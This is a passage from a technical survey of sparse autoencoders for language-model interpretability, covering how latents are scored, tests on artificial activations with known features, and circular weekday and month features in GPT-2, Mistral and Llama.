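Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic and DNA latents because Arabic text and DNA sequences are easy to define. A formula for text about fantasy games would be much harder to write. To find out whether the typical latent is readable, they needed a score that works for any subject.

Their first method was human judgement. A rater looked at the text on which a latent or neuron fires and the tokens it makes more likely, formed a hypothesis, and gave points for:

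- confidence in the hypothesis (0 to 3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0 to 5)
- how well the effects on the output fit it (0 to 3)
- whether any effects that didn't fit were clearly separated in size from those that did (0 or 1)
- how specific the hypothesis is (0 to 3)

The maximum score is 14, because the fourth item doesn't apply when the effects on the output fit perfectly. Many neurons seem to have a single meaning judging only by the examples that activate them most, so the rater scored examples from across the whole range of activation. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis. The difference is very large, but it comes from one rater, a co-author, who scored only 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which.

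Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment on an open one-layer model and also found many readable latents. But more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which he could not interpret.

Human rating is too slow for thousands of latents. Cunningham and colleagues used an automated procedure that researchers at OpenAI had designed for neurons earlier in 2023:

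1. GPT-4 reads five passages on which the latent fires strongly, with the latent's value at each token, and writes a description.
2. GPT-3.5 reads only the description and predicts the latent's value at each token of ten other passages. Five of these activate the latent strongly and five are random.
3. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

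The first five latents in one of the paper's dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one about the letter W scored 0.55. Many of the descriptions predict a latent's activity only loosely, so "highly interpretable" in the paper's title means interpretable relative to other methods.

Bricken and colleagues used a similar procedure with Claude, and latents again scored significantly higher than neurons. They also had Claude use the descriptions to judge whether a latent or neuron would make a given token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

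Gao and colleagues object that the OpenAI score depends too much on recall, the share of a latent's real activations that the description covers, and too little on precision, the share of predicted activations that are real. For example, one unit fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" gets a high score because it predicts every real activation and few of the random passages contain "stop" in another phrase to expose the error. The problem gets worse as latents become rarer and more specific. Bricken and colleagues partly guarded against it by including passages in which the tokens that most strongly activate a latent appear in other contexts. Another weakness of the scores is that latents from a network with random weights can also do well on them.

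### Comparison with other ways of choosing directions

Neurons are a fairly easy baseline to beat, especially in the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect individual coordinates to be interpretable. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also compared their latents with random directions and with directions found by two older statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible.

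For the main comparison, they trained dictionaries with twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. They trained each dictionary on 5 to 50 million activations, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They scored 150 directions from each method. In the model's early layers, the latents scored far higher than all the alternatives, but by layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they scored barely higher than the other methods.

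Cunningham and colleagues say the decline may occur because sparse autoencoders work less well in later layers or because the scoring is flawed. Late latents are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 wasn't shown. For instance, one latent in the last layer makes a closing parenthesis more likely.

The comparison might also have favoured the autoencoder because its latents are zero most of the time, whereas a PCA direction is active on about half of all inputs. The researchers tested this by allowing only the strongest few PCA or ICA directions to be active on each token, and found that the difference in sparsity explained only a small part of the autoencoder's advantage.

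Cunningham and colleagues also tested how changing latents affects the behaviour of Pythia-410M. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should predict "Bob". The researchers replaced some latent values with those from a version of the sentence containing a different name. They needed to replace fewer latents than PCA directions to move the model's predictions equally far towards the other name. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage. This result is better evidence than a readability score that the latents separate things the model uses separately, although it concerns a single task.

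### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Both studies left open whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Dead latents made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest.

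The best-known latent, from the largest dictionary, fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 of its activations and judged all the strong ones highly consistent with that description. Some of the weaker activations are on other San Francisco landmarks. The latent also fires on descriptions of the bridge in Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and on pictures of it, even though the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Templeton and colleagues had no good way to measure sensitivity for such latents, because collecting an unbiased sample of text about an abstract subject is hard.

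To test the Golden Gate latent's effect, they split each activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. They set the latent to ten times its highest value in the data, added the error back, and let the model continue. Sonnet then began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Because they kept the error term, the change in behaviour couldn't have come from information the autoencoder had lost.

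Ten times the maximum is far outside the latent's normal range. Templeton and colleagues report that such large values are typically needed for interesting results, perhaps because related latents would normally be active at the same time. At about 100 times the maximum, the model tends to produce nonsense. The intervention shows that the direction can push the output towards the bridge, but it is weaker evidence of how the model uses that direction at ordinary strengths.

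Templeton and colleagues also tried steering with a simpler kind of direction, the average activation on one or two texts about a subject minus the average on texts that lack it. They tested it on seven cases where steering with a latent had worked, a selection that favoured latents. The simpler direction did about as well in two cases and failed in five. They note that the simpler method might do as well as latents or better with more example texts. Later studies compared the two methods on practical tasks.

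Turning latents off tests the model under conditions closer to normal operation. When Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the five latents whose removal most affected the answer "Sacramento" represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. These look like steps in the reasoning. Most would have been hard to find by activity alone, since the Lakers latent, for example, was the 70th most active. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and in some other prompts they found no such intermediate steps.

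Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent TopK autoencoder on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Only 7% of its latents were dead, a far smaller share than in Anthropic's largest autoencoder. They found latents that respond to the same concept in several languages and to technical subjects such as algebraic rings. But they wrote that a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". They hoped that better methods and more scale would fix this. OpenAI was still using the method in 2025, when *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* described an autoencoder for GPT-4o with 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active per token.

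### What the reconstructions lost

Readable latents are of limited use if they leave out much of what the model computes. In the one-layer transformer, replacing the MLP's activations with the main dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as removing the MLP's output, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the MLP's benefit. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advise caution about these figures, partly because a transformer trained from scratch with a much smaller MLP could reach similar percentages.

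Replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions clearly worsened the performance of deeper models. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so this is a substantial decline from a change to one layer. In GPT-4, the same replacement reduced performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. An explanation built only from latents would therefore describe a noticeably weaker model.

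### Evidence on sparsity

None of these experiments directly tested whether activations are sums of a few features. The L0 values depended on settings the researchers chose. Cunningham and colleagues varied the strength of the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between the number of active latents and the accuracy of the reconstruction. If each activation contained a definite number of features, one might expect accuracy to improve quickly up to that number and slowly afterwards. They take the absence of such a change as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition, though they say confirming this would take many more experiments.

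Gao and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the activations have structure a sparse dictionary can use. They measured how quickly the reconstruction error falls as the number of latents $n$ grows. For GPT-2 Small it falls roughly as $n^{-0.26}$, and for random noise with the same number of dimensions roughly as $n^{-0.04}$. Doubling the dictionary thus removes about 16% of the reducible error for GPT-2 Small and 3% for noise. Real activations are clearly not like noise, but structures other than a sum of sparse features could also produce this difference.

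They also found that their curves fit much better if they assumed some error would remain no matter how many latents they added. They hadn't expected this, because an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything. They tentatively suggest that part of the activation is unstructured noise or has some other kind of structure.

Some latents weren't sparse. In GPT-2 Small, the two most frequently active latents tracked each token's position in the text and fired on about 40% and 35% of tokens. Gao and colleagues suspect they would have fired even more often if the TopK rule had allowed it.

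### Evidence on the number of features

The Anthropic and OpenAI dictionaries were mostly much wider than the activations they described. Cunningham and colleagues also trained dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions. These got interpretability scores similar to those of wider dictionaries, although the wider ones explained more of the variance. A high score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has more features than dimensions.

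The number of latents for a subject also did not settle at a particular value as the dictionary grew. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. Of the three, one responded more to letters, one responded more to digits, and one responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, but allowed that the question of the correct number might not be well posed.

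In Sonnet, whether a concept had its own latent depended heavily on how common it was. Templeton and colleagues looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept had about an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents for the same chance. The width a researcher chooses therefore strongly affects which concepts appear.

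Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues think this means the model has many more features than they found. The model might instead represent some boroughs by combining more general features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together would identify New York City.

The Anthropic researchers believe that their dictionaries in "Scaling Monosemanticity" are probably orders of magnitude too small, and that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet did. They have no estimate of the total number of features and don't know how they would recognise a complete set. They can't use the training loss to judge this, since they regard it as only a proxy for interpretability. The model may also spread a single feature over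 several layers, in which case a dictionary for one layer would capture only part of it.

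## Tests on artificial activations with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check a learned dictionary against them. Instead, they test autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. They choose a set of feature directions, usually at random. For each activation, they pick a few features, multiply each one's direction by a chosen strength, and add the results. They train the autoencoder only on these sums, then compare its decoder vectors with the original directions.

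Sparsity and overcompleteness hold by construction. Interpretability doesn't apply, because the features are random directions with no meaning. These experiments therefore test whether training finds the features when activations have exactly the form the method assumes.

### The first test

*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022) was the first paper to test sparse autoencoders as an interpretability method on artificial activations with known features. The researchers, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and combined about five of them in each activation. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The researchers thought the autoencoder might well learn directions that reconstructed the data but weren't the true ones.

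The sparse autoencoder recovered nearly all the true directions, which slightly surprised the researchers. This required an L1 penalty within a range that spanned almost a factor of ten. When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations well but learned the wrong directions. Recovery worked with dictionaries that had one to eight times as many latents as there were features.

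Sharkey and colleagues then looked for signs of success that don't require knowing the true features. On the artificial data, latents began to die once the dictionary had more of them than there were features. The directions in dictionaries of different sizes also matched best when the smaller dictionary was the right size. Neither sign appeared clearly when they trained autoencoders on the MLP activations of a small six-layer language model. No latents died even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. They listed several possible reasons, including dictionaries that were too small, too little training, noise in the activations, and features that have no single fixed direction. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected too little training.

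### Scoring a dictionary against the truth

Suppose three true features point in perpendicular directions, and the autoencoder has learned three latents. Latent A points halfway between features 1 and 2. Latents B and C both point exactly along feature 3.

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Sharkey and his colleagues found the most similar latent for each true feature and averaged the results:

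$$\text{mean max cosine similarity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_j \cos(f_i, w_j)$$

Features 1 and 2 both have a similarity of 0.71 with latent A, and feature 3 has a similarity of 1 with latent B, so the score is 0.80. This score is lenient, because the merged latent counts for two features and the duplicate doesn't lower the score. A stricter method counts the features whose best match is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the autoencoder has recovered one feature out of three.

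The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, using the pairing with the highest total similarity. Latent A can now be paired with feature 1 or feature 2 but not both. The other feature is paired with a latent that duplicates feature 3, with a similarity of 0. The MCC is $(0.71 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.57$. Despite its name, this version of the measure compares directions, not correlations between activities. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use it in *SynthSAEBench*, a set of standard artificial activations for comparing autoencoders.

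A latent can point the right way and still fire at the wrong times, as the amortisation gap shows. The F1 score measures the timing. Say that features 1 and 2 are each present on 10 of 100 activations, never together, and that latent A fires on all 20. As a detector of feature 1, it has a recall of 1, since it catches every occurrence, and a precision of 0.5, since half of its firings are false alarms. F1 combines the two:

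$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{1.5} = 0.67$$

Plain accuracy would be 90%, because the feature is absent and the latent is off on most activations. Accuracy is nearly always high for rare features, so it is of little use for judging how well a latent matches one.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues point out that earlier artificial tests typically had about two features per dimension, while autoencoders for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They therefore drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Features occurred independently, with an average of 20 per activation and strengths close to 1. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number per activation, which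 no one could know for a real model.

In the simpler version of the experiment, each feature was present in 1 in 160 activations. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

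Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on every activation allows the optimiser fewer alternative solutions. If so, the outcome depends on a small detail of how the limit is applied. The number of features varied between activations in these data, so BatchTopK's looser limit should have suited them.

In the other version, feature frequencies ranged from about one activation in 300,000 to one in 16. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Matryoshka found a few more mid-frequency features but missed some of the most common ones.

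The feature frequencies largely explain how an autoencoder can reconstruct so well with so few of the features. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, while the rarer half account for less than 1%, so an autoencoder could ignore that half and lose almost nothing in reconstruction. This fits what Templeton and colleagues saw in Claude 3 Sonnet, where common concepts had their own latents and rare ones usually didn't.

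In the simpler version, where every feature mattered equally, three autoencoder designs reconstructed most of the variance even though nearly all their directions were wrong. Unequal frequencies can't explain this result. With 3,200 latents spread over 100 dimensions, many combinations of 20 latents come close to a given activation.

### Features that depend on one another

SynthSAEBench is larger and includes some of the structure expected in language. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at once. Most of the features (10,880) belong to one of 128 family trees. A child feature can be present only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever can be present only if a dog is. Siblings exclude one another, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. A child is also stronger when its parent is stronger. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also added weak random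 correlations between features and made some features far more common than others.

Five autoencoder designs were each trained on 200 million activations, with 4,096 latents and an L0 between 15 and 45. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed about equally well. In all five designs, letting more latents fire raised recall but lowered precision, so no choice of L0 gave a near-perfect detector.

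Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes to find out how much better a detector could be. A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates with a threshold. Unlike an autoencoder, it learns from labels showing whether the feature is present. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

An autoencoder's encoder has much the same form as a set of probes, because each latent also takes a weighted sum and applies a threshold. The right weights would therefore have made its latents almost perfect detectors of these features, but training without labels didn't produce those weights. The limited power of a one-step encoder, which matters in some other settings, can't explain most of the shortfall here.

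The ranking of the designs is less certain. The family trees may have helped Matryoshka, because they resemble the structure its training was designed for. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka came last, with a mean max cosine similarity of 0.38 at 100 active latents, compared with 0.83 for TopK. They averaged over all the true features, and a dictionary with latents for only a quarter of them could hardly score 0.83, so their dictionaries were presumably wider than 4,096. Matryoshka's advantage when there are too few latents may not hold when there are enough.

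### Good reconstruction from wrong latents

Matching Pursuit autoencoders had the highest explained variance on SynthSAEBench but low F1 and MCC. They have no encoder. They choose latents one at a time:

1. Compute the dot product of every decoder vector with the activation.
2. Select the latent with the largest one and subtract its contribution.
3. Repeat with what is left over, until $k$ selections have been made.

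Suppose the dictionary exactly matches the three feature directions from the first section, $f_1 = (1, 0)$, $f_2 = (0, 1)$ and $f_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Features 1 and 2 are present with strengths 3 and 4, so the activation is $(3, 4)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 3, 4 and 5. Matching Pursuit selects latent 3 and subtracts $5f_3 = (3, 4)$, which leaves a remainder of zero. The reconstruction is perfect, but the only active latent represents feature 3, which is absent.

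A TopK encoder with the same directions and $k = 2$ would also choose wrongly. It would keep the readings 5 and 4 for latents 3 and 2 and reconstruct $(3, 8)$, far from the input. Training would then change the weights to reduce this large error. Matching Pursuit corrects for each choice in the next step, so it can choose wrong latents and still have a low loss.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether overlap between features was responsible. They kept the number of features the same and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. More overlap lowered the explained variance of every other design but raised that of Matching Pursuit, while Matching Pursuit's F1 and MCC fell. It was evidently using the chance overlaps to reconstruct activations without finding the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this danger is one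 reason more powerful encoders have rarely beaten the simple linear one.

### Crowding and rarity

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, give a reason to doubt that powerful encoders are the problem in general. They replaced the encoder with a search for the best sparse code of each activation. The search uses an L1 penalty to select the active latents, then recalculates their strengths without the penalty to undo the shrinkage it causes. Another term in the loss penalizes latents that fire together and point in nearly the same direction.

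The tests compared this method with six existing designs on artificial activations in 768 dimensions, with about 60 features present at once. They covered 16 combinations of the number of features and how unequal their frequencies were. The table shows the average cosine similarity between one-to-one matches for two of the existing designs. In the "very unequal" rows, a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank.

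| Design and frequencies | 3,072 features | 6,144 | 9,216 | 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, equal | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| L1, very unequal | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| TopK, equal | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| TopK, very unequal | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

In a space of this size, a random vector's closest match among more than 10,000 others has a similarity of about 0.15, so the lowest scores in the table are hardly better than chance. The same two designs were almost perfect with 3,072 equally common features. Choi and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity may explain why some earlier studies reported success and others failure. It also means TopK isn't reliably the exception that Korznikov and colleagues found. With 12,288 equally common features, though, TopK explained only 40% of the variance, so a researcher would have had some warning that the dictionary was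 bad.

Searching for the best code throughout training gave near-perfect recovery in all 16 combinations, so the activations contained enough information to find the features, but the existing designs did not use it. Some of these designs might have done better with longer training, since Choi and colleagues made five passes over a million activations, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 200 million.

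Searching for better codes helps little if the dictionary is already wrong. When Choi and colleagues kept trained TopK dictionaries and searched only for better codes, the correlation between latent values and true strengths rose from 0.86 to 0.95 for the best dictionary but stayed at 0.02 for the worst. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports the same pattern. A search recovered the codes almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, but didn't help with a dictionary that an autoencoder had learned. The paper's version of dictionary learning by search did well only up to about 1,000 features. The additions by Choi and colleagues therefore seem to matter, but the group has not yet shown that its method works on features arranged in families or with a dictionary that is too narrow.

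### How far the results carry over to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard artificial data as a best case. They argue that if an autoencoder fails when activations really are sums of a few features, it is unlikely to work on a language model, where activations may not have this structure. Korznikov and colleagues, who use independent features, similarly argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder.

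The artificial data may be harder than real activations in one way, because their feature directions are random or nearly random, while a language model learns its directions. The model could learn perpendicular directions for features that often occur together, so that they interfere less than they would with random directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features to include, how often each should occur, or how strongly the features should be related. They also acknowledge that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to model.

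The experiment with 3,200 features is especially crowded. Its ratio of 32 features per dimension may be realistic, but the overlap between features depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the ratio. If features point in random directions, the similarity between a typical feature and its nearest neighbour is more than 0.35 for 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, but about 0.09 at the same ratio in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. Gemma would need more than $10^{60}$ features to be as crowded as the artificial data by this measure.

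Interference is a further difficulty when 20 features are present in only 100 dimensions. Even if an encoder used the true feature directions to read an activation, each absent feature's small overlaps with the 20 present features would add up. More than 50 absent features would have readings above 1, the typical strength of a present feature, so an encoder this simple could not reliably tell present features from absent ones. The interference averages out over many activations, which may be how TopK could still find the directions.

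This objection is weaker against SynthSAEBench. A typical feature there has a similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce roughly the same similarity in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The linear probes also succeed, which shows that the features are easy enough to read.

The width of the dictionary is a better objection to SynthSAEBench. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three-quarters of the features can't have their own latent, and the autoencoder can lower its loss by mixing some of them into the latents it has. This effect, called feature hedging, would reduce F1 even if training worked perfectly. The probes avoid this problem because each is trained for one feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that dictionaries for language models are also too narrow, so a useful method has to work despite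 this. That is a good reason to test with a narrow dictionary, but the narrowness makes the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 hard to interpret. Narrowness can't fully explain failed recovery, however, because the autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues had one latent for every feature.

These tests don't provide an estimate of how many features an autoencoder finds in a language model. In the artificial data, the share of features found ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on choices that nobody can yet match to a real model. TopK's advantage on artificial data also didn't carry over to Gemma's activations, where it did little better than versions of itself with random parts frozen. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the advantage was an artefact of their simplified data.

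Accurate reconstruction from a few latents doesn't prove that the latents are the model's features, as the earlier example with two variables showed. These experiments show that this is true even when activations really are sparse sums of features. Autoencoders can also miss sparse, linear features that are present, so a poor result on a language model isn't necessarily evidence against such features. To tell whether the features are absent or the autoencoder missed them, researchers need scores that track recovery on real activations, where the true features are unknown. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes how to test scores using artificial data. Researchers train autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, score them with the usual benchmarks for language models, and check whether the scores rise and fall with the true quality of the dictionary.

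## Weekdays on a circle, and whether real activations are sparse sums

A language model's activations, unlike artificial ones, may not be sparse sums, and L0 can't show whether they are. We can learn more from concepts that seem to need several directions at once, the error that remains after reconstruction, and latents that fire on a large share of tokens.

### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that take up more than one direction. They expected an autoencoder to represent such a feature with several latents that point in similar directions, so they proceeded as follows:

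1. Group the latents whose decoder vectors have a high cosine similarity.
2. Reconstruct the activations using only the latents in one group.
3. Plot the results along their principal components and look for a shape.

In GPT-2, one group produced the seven weekdays in order around a circle. Other groups produced circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for weekdays and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, which also set the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

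A feature that takes two numbers to describe may be made of simpler features. These could be independent, like latitude and longitude, or they could be like dog breeds, each with its own direction and only one present at a time. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the space splits it in either of these ways. They scored how close each group came to this definition, since real data seldom meet it exactly. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups.

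In Mistral, putting "very early on" before a weekday moved its activation towards the previous day, and "very late on" moved it towards the next. This is evidence against the weekdays being seven separate on/off features whose directions point to the corners of a heptagon. If they were, with only one present at a time, the activations would be sparse sums, but none would fall between the corners.

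### Whether the model uses the circle

To find out whether the circles affect a model's output, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering all 49 combinations of a weekday and a number of days from one to seven. Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent task with months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the weekday prompts and 10 of the month prompts correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

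They then fitted a plane in which each weekday's activation lies near its proper place on a circle. At the token for the weekday, they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they placed the activation at other points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the angle.

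The plane found by grouping latents worked nearly as well as the fitted one at the same layer of Mistral. Two layers earlier, it still worked, but the fitted plane had almost no effect. The autoencoder had therefore found something the model uses, although no single latent represented it.

How the model uses the circle is less clear. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead of rotating around the circle to add days. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from this prompt into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. When they copied in the other direction, the model converted the sum 14 to February.

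The month circle is present at the word "August", but at the end of the prompt, where the addition happens, it can't be reliably detected until several layers later. It stores the input and then the answer, while other parts of the activation compute the sum. Those parts are also circles, on which numbers repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, among other periods. Changing the position on those circles changed the answer, although Feucht and colleagues had to multiply the change by ten. The result corrects the account of the arithmetic but gives more examples of features that need two directions.

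### What an autoencoder does to a circle

If the days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at $(1, 0)$, then Tuesday is at $(0.62, 0.78)$ and Wednesday is at $(-0.22, 0.97)$.

An autoencoder could represent the plane by its two axes. Latents can't be negative, so this takes four of them, pointing along $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Monday uses one latent, and each of the other six days uses two. Tuesday's two have values 0.62 and 0.78, so its sparsity penalty is $1.40\lambda$. The average over the week is $1.27\lambda$.

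The autoencoder could instead have one latent for each day. Every reconstruction is still exact, only one latent is active at a time, and the penalty is always $\lambda$. The objective therefore favours seven latents with narrow meanings over the two coordinates. A person reading the dictionary would find a clear latent for Tuesday but no sign that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

If the activations fill the whole circle, there is no obvious number of latents at which to stop. Suppose that $n$ evenly spaced latents cover the circle and only the nearest one is active. A point at an angle $\varphi$ from its latent has a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$, as a fraction of its squared length. The average error is 18% with 4 latents, 5% with 8 and 0.6% with 24. Covering a continuous shape with many narrow latents is called tiling.

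### Why extra width can go into finer tiles

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained L1-penalised autoencoders on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and it could take dozens of latents to level off. They use "feature manifold" to mean a feature whose values form a shape in several dimensions, such as this circle.

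They treat the training of a dictionary as a problem of dividing latents among features. If feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the remaining loss when the feature is present. For a feature that is simply on or off, the first latent removes most of the loss and a second adds nothing, so the next latent should go to the next most common feature. A circle continues to offer small gains, and if it is common, these can outweigh a large gain on something rare.

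For example, suppose a circle is present on one token in 1,000. In the calculation above, going from 8 latents to 24 lowers the average error by 0.044 when the circle is present. Averaged over all tokens and divided among the 16 added latents, this is a reduction of about 2.8 millionths per latent. A new latent for an on/off feature of strength 1 that occurs once in a million tokens lowers the average error by at most one millionth. The autoencoder with the lowest loss would therefore tile the circle and miss the rare feature. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary with 100 million latents covered just 3 million features.

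However, the tiling depended on every point being the same distance from the centre. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, which is the solution with opposite pairs along each axis. This may be because the encoder uses a fixed threshold, which can't mark out a narrow angle when the radius changes. For example, a latent that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.9)$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate, fires only within 26 degrees of the direction $(1,0)$ at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5.

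Michaud and colleagues regard this as the best argument that tiling may not be a serious problem in practice, and the cone-shaped weekday feature in GPT-2 does have a varying radius. But they tested ReLU and JumpReLU designs, and a TopK encoder might tile anyway, because it ranks the readings and changing the radius doesn't change their order. Tiling should also produce many latents with almost identical directions, and they found few of these in autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B.

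Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined five autoencoder designs, including TopK, trained on Llama-3.1-8B. For each of several known manifolds, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Most manifolds were spread over many overlapping latents, which they call dilution. The explained variance kept rising well past the few latents that a two-dimensional shape would have needed if the autoencoder had learned its axes. The latents also didn't typically show the pattern expected from clean tiling, in which they would almost never fire together. For example, among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others indicated the decade.

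This makes it hard to recognise a manifold from individual latents. Bhalla and colleagues had some success reassembling manifolds by looking for latents that fire together more or less often than their other connections would predict. The method recovered shapes for temperature and colour, and one they hadn't known about for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider it a workaround, because many latents take part in several patterns.

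It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable ones beyond the calendar circles, and Bhalla and colleagues found most of theirs by choosing concepts that vary continuously and writing sentences about them.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

If activations were sparse sums and a dictionary lacked only the rarer features, its error should consist of those missing features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error fits this description. Using public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they fitted a linear map to predict the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$.

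If a missing feature's direction overlaps little with the others, a linear map can pick it out, so error made of missing features should be largely predictable. Across the autoencoders, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error. The squared length of the error was even more predictable, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained in most cases. Wider autoencoders also did badly on the same tokens as narrower ones.

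In the middle layers they studied most closely, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the unpredictable part stayed about the same size at a fixed L0. If this continued, even much wider dictionaries would not remove the unpredictable part. In other layers, that part did fall somewhat.

Three checks suggested that the two parts differ in kind:

- The squared length of the unpredictable part was harder to predict from the activation. For a sum of on/off features with perpendicular directions, the squared length is itself a linear function of the activation, so it should be easy to predict.
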